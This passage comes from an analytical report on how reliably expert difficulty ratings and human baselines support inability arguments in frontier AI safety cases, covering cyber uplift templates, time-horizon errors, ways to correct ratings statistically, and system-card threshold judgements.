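A pass mark based on total scores can also mislead when the estimate of novices' performance is right. If novices solve 40% of the exercises and the model solves a different 30%, a novice with the model might solve 70%. To detect this, the developer would have to compare results exercise by exercise or test novices working with the model.

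### Where expert estimates enter the cyber safety-case template

Goemans and colleagues show how a safety case can depend on estimates of attackers' ability. Their template breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims that each need evidence. One is that the model can't uplift a "technical non-expert" who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

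The template defines uplift as raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled type of attacker. A technical non-expert might be a data analyst who knows little or nothing about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on the attack. The next type up is an apprentice, who typically has one to three years of professional security experience.

1. The developer chooses two sets of hacking exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them.
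2. It establishes how non-experts and apprentices would score using only internet search.
3. It sets the pass mark at the apprentices' score.
4. It tests the model, for example with a person supervising and giving hints. If the model scores no higher than the apprentices, the developer concludes that it can't lift a non-expert to their level.

The second step of the template can use experiments or experts' estimates of how proficient each type of attacker would be. Goemans and colleagues consider experiments the ideal method, but warn that volunteers may have different motivations and constraints from real attackers. They also say that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data from such experiments.

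Because this pass mark is the apprentices' score, an estimate of that score can be wrong in the same dangerous way as an estimate of novices' scores. If experts think apprentices would score 50% but apprentices would actually score 25%, a model that scores 30% will pass even though it outperforms them. The definition of uplift also leaves out smaller improvements. A model that raised non-experts' scores from 10% to 24% would more than double them, but this wouldn't count as uplift because they would still be below the apprentices' score.

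An experiment can be wrong in the other direction, by underestimating what attackers can do unaided. Participants in RAND's hacking trial had only eight hours, but the template's non-expert has several weeks. If people would solve more exercises with more time, a pass mark based on the trial will be too low and will make the model look more dangerous than it is.

Goemans and colleagues list two doubts about the choice of tasks and pass marks. Developers may be tempted to choose tasks that their model does badly on, and combined scores may not capture everything a model can do. Neither doubt covers the possibility that experts honestly misjudge how attackers would score. In the template, Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative pass marks for other uncertainties, such as attackers having better training data than the evaluators. Conservative pass marks would work here too, but the developer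 would need some idea of how large the experts' errors are to know how far to lower the pass mark.

### A time horizon that falls short of the target

A developer can also argue that a model's time horizon is much shorter than the target task. In the success curve, the probability that a model completes a task depends on β(log h − log t), where h is the horizon, t is the true human time and β is the steepness. Suppose experts rate every task k times too short, so that the rated time is r = t/k. Then log t = log r + log k, and

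β(log h − log t) = β(log(h/k) − log r).

The right-hand side has the same form as the left, but with r in place of t and h/k in place of h. An evaluator who uses the rated times will therefore find the correct steepness but a horizon too short by a factor of k.

The result does not depend on the S-shaped curve. Nguyen and Fithian calculate horizons from more flexible curves, but those horizons are still human times, so dividing every human time by k also divides the horizons by k.

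Counting doublings converts such an error into months. If ratings are eight times too short, the true horizon is three doublings longer than the developer believes, because 2³ = 8. If horizons double every four months, the model is a year ahead of where it seems to be. The table also includes the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus Research found for hacking.

| Ratings too short by a factor of | Doublings | Months, if horizons double every 4 months | Months, if horizons double every 5.7 months |
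| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| 8 | 3 | 12 | 17 |

Suppose a developer measures a horizon of 1 hour, and the attack would take a skilled person 64 hours. The gap is six doublings, so at four months per doubling, the developer expects two years to pass before a model has a 50% chance of completing the attack. If the test tasks were rated eight times too short, the true horizon is 8 hours and only one year remains.

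The attack could succeed long before its chance of success reaches 50%. With a steepness of 1, a model with a 1-hour horizon would complete a 64-hour task about 1.5% of the time, and one with an 8-hour horizon about 11% of the time. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 14% for the weaker model and 69% for the stronger. Real attempts are less independent, so making ten of them would raise the chance of success by less than this calculation suggests. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred statistical model allows for correlation between repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task.

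Kwa and colleagues say that measuring horizons at success rates of 95% or more would require very large sets of tasks with almost no labelling errors. The same requirement probably applies to estimating success rates of 1% or 2%, which an inability argument may need to do. A few long tasks with badly wrong human times could account for most of a weak model's rare successes.

### When an eightfold error is plausible

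The figure of 8 comes from METR's check of the shortest software repairs, but the times METR had assumed for longer repairs were about right. If that pattern holds more widely, experts would underrate the difficulty of short test tasks but rate a long attack about right, so the errors would not cancel.

But the same pattern suggests that the error is smaller for strong models, whose horizons depend mainly on long tasks. An eightfold error is therefore more plausible for a model with a horizon of a few minutes. For long tasks, METR's times could be too short or too long, so it's unclear whether correcting them would bring the strongest models closer to the target.

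Converting the error into months is also less reliable for short horizons. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, so moving from a 4-minute to a 32-minute horizon may require only a small gain in ability, which developers could make in much less than a year. An eightfold error at longer horizons would correspond to a larger difference in ability.

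### Doubts that defeat a step in a safety case

Safety engineers call a doubt that could invalidate part of a safety case a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply this idea to the template by Goemans and colleagues. They distinguish three kinds of defeater, and each has an equivalent for the claim that a model can't help novices attack the water company:

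- *Rebutting:* evidence that the claim is false, such as a trial in which novices do much better with the model.
- *Undermining:* a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the discovery that the person who rated the exercises has never seen a novice attempt one.
- *Undercutting:* a reason why the evidence doesn't support the claim even if it is accurate. For example, the model really did fail the exercises, but they are harder than the attack.

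In Barrett and colleagues' method, a claim counts as unsupported until someone has investigated every defeater against it, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the model is safe to release. A developer therefore can't dismiss a doubt about difficulty ratings just because nobody has shown that the ratings are wrong. If the doubt is justified, the developer has to change the argument or the system, unless the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

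This rule is demanding, and a developer with dozens of open doubts has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would start with doubts that challenge a reasoning step, then rank most of the others by likelihood, importance and the effort needed to resolve them. Doubt about whether the exercises are easier than the attack challenges a reasoning step, so it would come early even if resolving it required an expensive trial.

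Their checklist includes a case where a developer notices that a proxy task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one. But a developer can only notice this if its difficulty figures are roughly right, and outsiders may be more likely to question those figures. Barrett and colleagues recommend external reviewers who deliberately look for flaws, and Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read a "risk case" from independent experts alongside the developer's safety case.

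Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence each part of an argument would need, using a small fragment of a safety case with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each part needed about 99.3% confidence, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If one part were a difficulty rating that deserved only 80% confidence, the conclusion could not deserve more than 80%, however certain the other six were. Barrett and colleagues caution that such figures are subjective and may not reliably measure how safe a system is.

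### Ratings as one strand among several

A developer could reply that its safety case does not depend on difficulty ratings alone. It may also have results from other tests, interviews with specialists and a trial with novices. If these agree, a mistake in the ratings might not matter much.

Barrett and colleagues agree that diverse evidence can increase confidence, and they give a formula for how much. Let C be the claim that the model can't help novices, and let E₁ and E₂ be two pieces of evidence. Then

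P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left-hand side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence increases confidence in the claim. It is large when the second piece is unlikely given the first alone, but likely if the claim is also true.

Suppose a developer is 80% confident in the claim after the model fails a first set of exercises. The same specialist then rates a second set, and the model fails that set too. If the claim is true, the model had a 95% chance of failing the second set. If the claim is false, the specialist has probably underrated the difficulty of both sets, and the model had a 90% chance of failing the second. The overall chance of the second failure was 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.94. The developer's confidence should rise only to 0.8 × 0.95/0.94, or about 81%.

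Suppose instead that the second piece of evidence is a trial in which novices do no better with the model than without it. This result again has a 95% chance of occurring if the claim is true, but only a 20% chance if it is false. Its overall chance is 80%, and observing it raises confidence in the claim to 95%. The 20% is optimistic for a small trial, since the laboratory trial would have missed a tripling of the odds of success 27% of the time. With 27% instead, confidence would still rise to about 93%.

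So the reply works if the other evidence does not depend on the same ratings, but not if the developer uses one specialist's judgements to choose the proxy tasks, set the pass mark and estimate the human times. If that specialist underrated the exercises' difficulty, the model would look too safe by all three methods, and their agreement would add little evidence.

If a developer has no independent evidence, it can at least test how much the conclusion depends on the ratings. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask developers to identify the simplifications in a safety argument and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. In the example of the 64-hour attack, the horizon would still be well short of the attack if the ratings were wrong by a factor of eight. The ratings might therefore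 be good enough to justify releasing the model for three months, but not publishing its weights, because the developer could never take them back.

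## When is a cheap rating good enough?

Timing people on every hard task would cost more than most evaluators can spend, so many difficulty figures will remain ratings. Whether a rating is good enough depends on what the developer wants to conclude and how far the test result is from the point where that conclusion would change.

### Claims that a rating can support

A rating is enough when a claim depends only on the order of the tasks, provided the raters get the order right. An evaluator can use ratings to start a model on easy exercises and stop after a long run of failures, or to check that a test doesn't contain only hard tasks. Neither decision would change if every rating were a quarter of the true time.

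Some arguments that a model can't do a task also depend only on which of two tasks is harder, and sometimes that follows logically. In the laboratory trial with novices, participants had to grow cells before they could produce the virus, so growing cells can't be harder than the whole procedure. A model that can't grow cells can't carry out the procedure alone, however difficult experts think either one is. Experts only have to judge whether the procedure can be done without growing cells. But the argument is weaker if the model works with a person, because someone who can already grow cells may need help only with the rest.

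A rating can also be enough when the model falls short by much more than the rating could be wrong. Suppose an expert's rating of the target task has the error METR considers typical, a standard deviation of 1.08 in the natural logarithm, and the average error in the test tasks' ratings has a standard deviation of 0.7. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(1.08² + 0.7²) = 1.29. For 95% confidence, the developer has to allow for the true gap between horizon and target being about 8 times smaller than the rated gap (exp(1.645 × 1.29) ≈ 8).

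The developer also needs a gap large enough to make success unlikely. With a steepness of 1, a model's success rate falls to 1% only on tasks 99 times as long as its horizon, so the rated gap has to be about 99 × 8, or roughly 800. For a model with a one-minute horizon, the attack would have to be rated at 13 hours or more. For a one-hour horizon, it would have to take a skilled person 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR measured at 12 hours, it would have to take almost five years. Early language models could pass such a test easily, but few attacks are long enough for the strongest current models to pass it.

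Developers can sometimes choose figures that err toward making the model look more dangerous than it is. For a time-horizon argument, that means using the longest plausible times for the test tasks and the shortest plausible time for the target task. A first-solve time, for instance, is usually shorter than a typical professional would need, so it is cautious when used for a target attack but not when used for a test exercise. If the model still looks incapable with cautious figures, more accurate ones would only strengthen that conclusion. If it looks capable, the cheap rating can't settle the question, and the developer can decide whether to pay for a trial.

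Ratings also deserve more trust when the raters know the reference population. An instructor who has taught an introductory security course for years may remember what share of students finish each exercise in an afternoon, so the rating is partly a remembered measurement. An evaluator can test this by asking the instructor to predict recorded but unpublished results. Goemans and colleagues mention a similar tool, prediction evaluations, which test how well someone can forecast results under untested conditions. But knowing the population does not guarantee accuracy. The programmers in Anthropic's sample knew their own code, and their estimates were still only moderately accurate.

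### Claims that need measurements

Ratings are least useful when a model scores close to the pass mark. Suppose experts estimate that apprentices would solve half of a set of exercises, and past estimates of this kind have been wrong by up to 15 percentage points. The true pass mark could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. A score of 20% is below this range and a score of 80% is above it, but a score of 45% could be on either side of the pass mark. The developer can therefore test the model first and pay for human participants only if the score falls within the range.

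Long tasks need measurements because errors in judging each step can multiply, and because few people have been observed completing such tasks. Liu and colleagues also expect completion times to vary more between people as tasks get longer. If they are right, an error estimate based on one-hour tasks will be too small for week-long tasks.

Expert ratings of how hard a task is for novices are unreliable unless the rater often watches novices, because experts have lost many of the clues to what beginners find hard. If the skill is learned by practice, the difficulty also changes as the novice works. A beginner might ruin half of all cell cultures in the first week and one in ten after two months. A rating of 50% for the chance of success would be right for the first week but far too low for an attacker who has practised for two months. A trial can track this change by recording the success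 rate each week, which a single rating cannot do.

### Timing a sample and correcting the rest

An evaluator who can't time people on every task can time them on some and use the results to correct the other ratings:

1. Sort the tasks by rated time and choose a sample at random from every part of the range.
2. Recruit people from the reference population to attempt the sampled tasks, and record the failures as well as the times.
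3. Fit a line that relates the measured times to the rated ones.
4. Use the line to correct the ratings of the remaining tasks.

The line has the form

log(measured) = a + b·log(rated) + error.

The number a measures a mistake that affects all tasks alike. If every task takes people four times as long as its rating, then b is 1 and a is log 4, or 1.39. When b is below 1, the raters underestimate short tasks by a larger factor than long ones, and they may overestimate the longest. The error term is how far a particular task falls from the line, and its typical size is called the residual standard deviation.

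When b is 1, the evaluator estimates a as the average of log(measured/rated) over the timed tasks. With 20 timed tasks and a residual standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of that average is 0.9/√20 = 0.20. A 95% confidence interval for 20 observations extends 2.09 standard errors, or 0.42, in each direction. Since exp(0.42) is 1.52, the evaluator knows the average correction to within a factor of about 1.5.

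The estimate for a single untimed task is much more uncertain than the average correction, because the task's own error adds to the uncertainty in the average. The combined standard deviation is 0.9 × √(1 + 1/20) = 0.92, so the true time could plausibly differ from the estimate by a factor of up to exp(2.09 × 0.92), or about 6.9, in either direction. If an expert rates an exercise at two hours and the average correction is fourfold, the best estimate is eight hours, but the true time could plausibly be anywhere from just over one hour to 55. The next table shows that timing more tasks improves the average correction but soon stops improving the estimates for single tasks.

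| Timed tasks | Average correction known to within a factor of | Single corrected task known to within a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.1 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 6.2 |

Corrected ratings can support a claim about a time horizon, which depends on many tasks, but not an argument that depends on a particular exercise being easier than a particular attack.

The residual of 0.9 is also somewhat optimistic. If one person attempts each task, METR's spreads for experts' errors (1.08) and for differences between people (0.78) combine to 1.33, and 20 tasks would give the average correction to within a factor of 1.9. Using the 20 attempts on only five tasks, with four people on each, would be a mistake. With the same figures, it would measure those five tasks well but leave the average correction uncertain by a factor of about 4, because most of the uncertainty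 comes from differences in the raters' errors between tasks.

For novices, success rates are often more useful than times, and an evaluator can fit the same kind of line to the log odds of success. The fit needs more than a few tasks, as the laboratory trial shows. On average, the odds of unaided success at its three core tasks were about a third of what Hong and colleagues had assumed. But with only three tasks, the 95% interval for the average correction runs from dividing the odds by 45 to multiplying them by 4.5, which is too wide to correct a rating of a fourth laboratory task.

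A correction also applies only to the raters, field and population it was derived from. Another expert may have different rating habits, and the same expert may judge the difficulty of web exercises well but that of cryptography exercises badly.

### Why the sample must include the hardest tasks

METR's check of six software repairs illustrates how badly a correction can go wrong outside the range of the timed tasks. Its contractors took 8.4 times the assumed time on the short repairs but only 1.1 times on the two-hour ones. Three reasonable ways of extending these results give very different times for a repair rated at eight hours:

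- *The same factor everywhere.* An evaluator who had timed only the short repairs would multiply every rating by 8.4, which gives 67 hours.
- *A line through both groups.* This has a b of 0.41, and it gives just under 4 hours.
- *A fixed delay.* If being new to the code adds half an hour to every repair, the answer is 8.5 hours.

The last of these seems the most plausible, because it is odd to conclude that a repair rated at eight hours takes four when people needed slightly longer than expected on the repairs rated at two. But six repairs are too few to decide between them, and one person's successful attempt at an eight-hour repair would probably rule out at least one of them.

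The formula for the uncertainty of a fitted line explains the general problem. At a rated log time x, the standard error of the average correction is

s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/S).

Here s is the residual standard deviation, n is the number of timed tasks, and x̄ is their average rated log time. S is the sum of the timed tasks' squared distances from x̄. The second term under the root is zero in the middle of the sample and grows quickly outside the sample's range. If an evaluator times 20 tasks, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 15 minutes and 2 hours, and s is 0.9, the average correction for 16-hour tasks is uncertain by a factor of about 8. If the evaluator spreads the 20 tasks from 15 minutes to 16 hours, the factor falls to 2.3.

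Evaluators have a strong incentive to time short tasks rather than long ones, since one 16-hour attempt costs as much as 64 attempts at a 15-minute task. But a strong model's time horizon depends mostly on the long tasks. AISI would have enough timings for its narrow cyber suite if they were spread evenly across task lengths, but few are for the six longest tasks.

The longest tasks also produce the most failures. If the evaluator leaves those failures out of the fit, the long tasks will seem shorter than they are, and the fitted b will be too low.

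### Comparing cheaper improvements

Evaluators who can't afford to time a sample of tasks can still improve their ratings, but most inexpensive methods improve the ranking of tasks by difficulty more than the estimates of how difficult each task is.

| Method | Order | Level | Extra work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters attempt the task before seeing the solution | Probably improves | Improves for people like the rater | Up to the length of the task |
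| Several independent raters | Improves | Improves only where their errors differ | One more rating per task for each rater |
| Pairwise comparison | Probably improves | No change, unless some of the tasks have measured times | Up to 177 comparisons to sort 40 tasks |
| Published ranges | No change | No change, but shows the possible error | Almost none |

Having raters attempt the exercise before they read the solution is the most useful of these, because it produces a crude measurement. The evaluator can stop each rater after an hour. If the rater finishes in 40 minutes, the evaluator has one expert's time. If the rater is still working when the hour ends, the evaluator knows that the exercise takes at least one expert more than an hour, which is enough to show that a specialist's estimate of "15 minutes" is too low for that expert. Forty exercises would take at most 40 hours, or $4,000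 at the $100 an hour that METR advertised. A timed sample of 20 tasks averaging four hours each would cost about $8,000 before bonuses.

If raters share a bias, adding more of them soon stops helping much. Suppose one rater is usually within a factor of four of the true time, and half of the variance in the error is common to all raters. Four raters would reduce the factor to about 3, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 2.7. But disagreement among raters can help an evaluator choose which exercises to time. If four specialists rate an exercise at 20 minutes, 1 hour, 3 hours and 10 hours, the evaluator should time someone on that exercise first. Exercises chosen this way should be timed in addition to the random sample, because they are not typical of the rest.

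Pairwise comparison is useful for inability arguments because judges can include the target task. Nobody can time a real attack on the water company, but specialists can say whether it would be harder than an exercise that took professionals 8 hours and easier than one that took them 20. This places the attack on a scale of measured times without anyone having to estimate how long it would take. Judges could still share a mistaken belief about how the attack compares with tidy exercises.

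Publishing a range lets readers check whether the conclusion holds at the least reassuring value, though it doesn't make the rating more accurate. Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, and timing a few tasks can show by how much. Suppose a specialist gives ranges meant to contain the true time nine times out of ten, but only half of the measured times fall inside them. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ranges should be 2.4 times as wide on that scale, so a rating of "4 to 8 hours" becomes 2.4 to 13 hours.

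The same checks apply to estimates from language models, which cost almost nothing. A timed sample could correct a consistent error, such as Gemini 3 Pro's and GPT-5.2's overestimates of how long hacking exercises take. But the two models barely distinguished the longer software repairs from each other, so no correction to their estimates could reliably rank those repairs by length.

### When the model solves everything

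Better ratings can't support an inability argument if the model no longer fails the tasks. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had reached this point on the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite. GPT-5.5 had sometimes failed one of these tasks, but it solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI reports that without this limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon.

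If the model completes every task, a success curve with a longer horizon always fits the results better than one with a shorter horizon, so the results set no upper bound on the horizon. Even with the limit on text, AISI's upper error bars for the two models are very wide, and its tasks are too short to show how quickly the models' reliability would decline on longer ones.

New difficulty ratings wouldn't let the suite support an argument that the newest models lack an ability. That argument needs a failure, a low score or an upper limit on the time horizon, and the suite no longer provides any of these for the newest models. If the six tasks turned out to take experts two hours instead of eight or more, the models' success would be less impressive, but it still wouldn't be evidence of an inability.

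It also doesn't follow that these models could break into a real water company, because AISI's longer tests use small, undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed two of these tests, "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. AISI is developing harder tests, some with active defences. If models fail those, difficulty figures will matter again, and AISI will need new ones for tasks that are longer and more expensive to time.

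### Capabilities that Anthropic still judges absent

Anthropic's most recent system cards make two main inability claims, one about biological and chemical weapons and one about AI research. Both compare the models with experts instead of novices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, uses two thresholds for weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to produce and use known weapons. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed this threshold, so it assumes that this one has and relies on safeguards such as filters and access controls. Anthropic therefore no longer needs to settle what novices find hard before it applies those safeguards.

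CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed CB-2. The table shows the main human comparisons Anthropic reports.

| Test | Human comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning attacks with experts | Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means comparable to a world-leading expert | Median of 2 from biologists; no expert gave a 4 |
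| Protecting a crop from an engineered disease | Two teams with relevant specialists and three without, all using the model | Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart |
| Designing RNA sequences | 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology | The model matched the top performers |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | None; the benchmark is another AI model | The model beat the benchmark |

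The RNA test is the only one with a measured human baseline, and the model did about as well as the best participants. On the prediction part, it scored above the 90th percentile of participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the top human score. Anthropic describes such ability as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. Participants had at most three hours, whereas designing, testing and deploying a novel weapon would be a long project. Matching people on a short task doesn't show that the model could replace a specialist throughout such a project, but the result doesn't support the claim that it couldn't.

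The crop exercise weakens the claim somewhat. Teams had 16 hours, and the best team without a relevant specialist outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario, although specialists were still modestly better at noticing technical problems. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but testing that rating of unaided difficulty would have required a team working without it.

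The judgement that the model has not reached CB-2 therefore depends mostly on experts' opinions of its work. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak plans too readily and made mistakes that only a specialist would notice. These experts probably know much more about what a leading specialist can do than about what a novice can do, which supports using their ratings here. A timed trial would also be very hard to arrange because there are so few world-leading specialists to recruit.

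But the ratings are not precise. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3 on the scale), while a third gave it 0. An average of such different scores would mean little, and nobody has measured how much more a model rated 4 would help than one rated 3. The experts also used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that some of its weaknesses were more pronounced than in the released version. If so, the ratings would make the released model look safer than it is. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence. It has applied stricter biological safeguards than its CB-1 judgement alone would require, so a rating error would do less harm than if safety depended only on the model's inability.

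Anthropic has stopped using many of its automated tests to decide whether a model crosses the threshold for AI research, because recent models have beaten the highest human scores on them. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. The staff know the reference population extremely well because it is made up of them and their colleagues. But their employer wants to release the model, so outside checks are valuable.

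Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, makes the same two judgements, that the model is only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks and is still far from replacing Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design, which ran the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1, among the outside organisations that tested the model before release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic says the external results are consistent with its own conclusion, but METR did not set out to verify any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

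Inability claims can also become outdated quickly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic applied lighter biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because 2025 tests had found that these models could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. By September 2026 Anthropic no longer considered this true of its newer models and had tightened its rules. A developer has to repeat the argument for each new model, but it can reuse the human results as long as the new model still fails some of the tasks.
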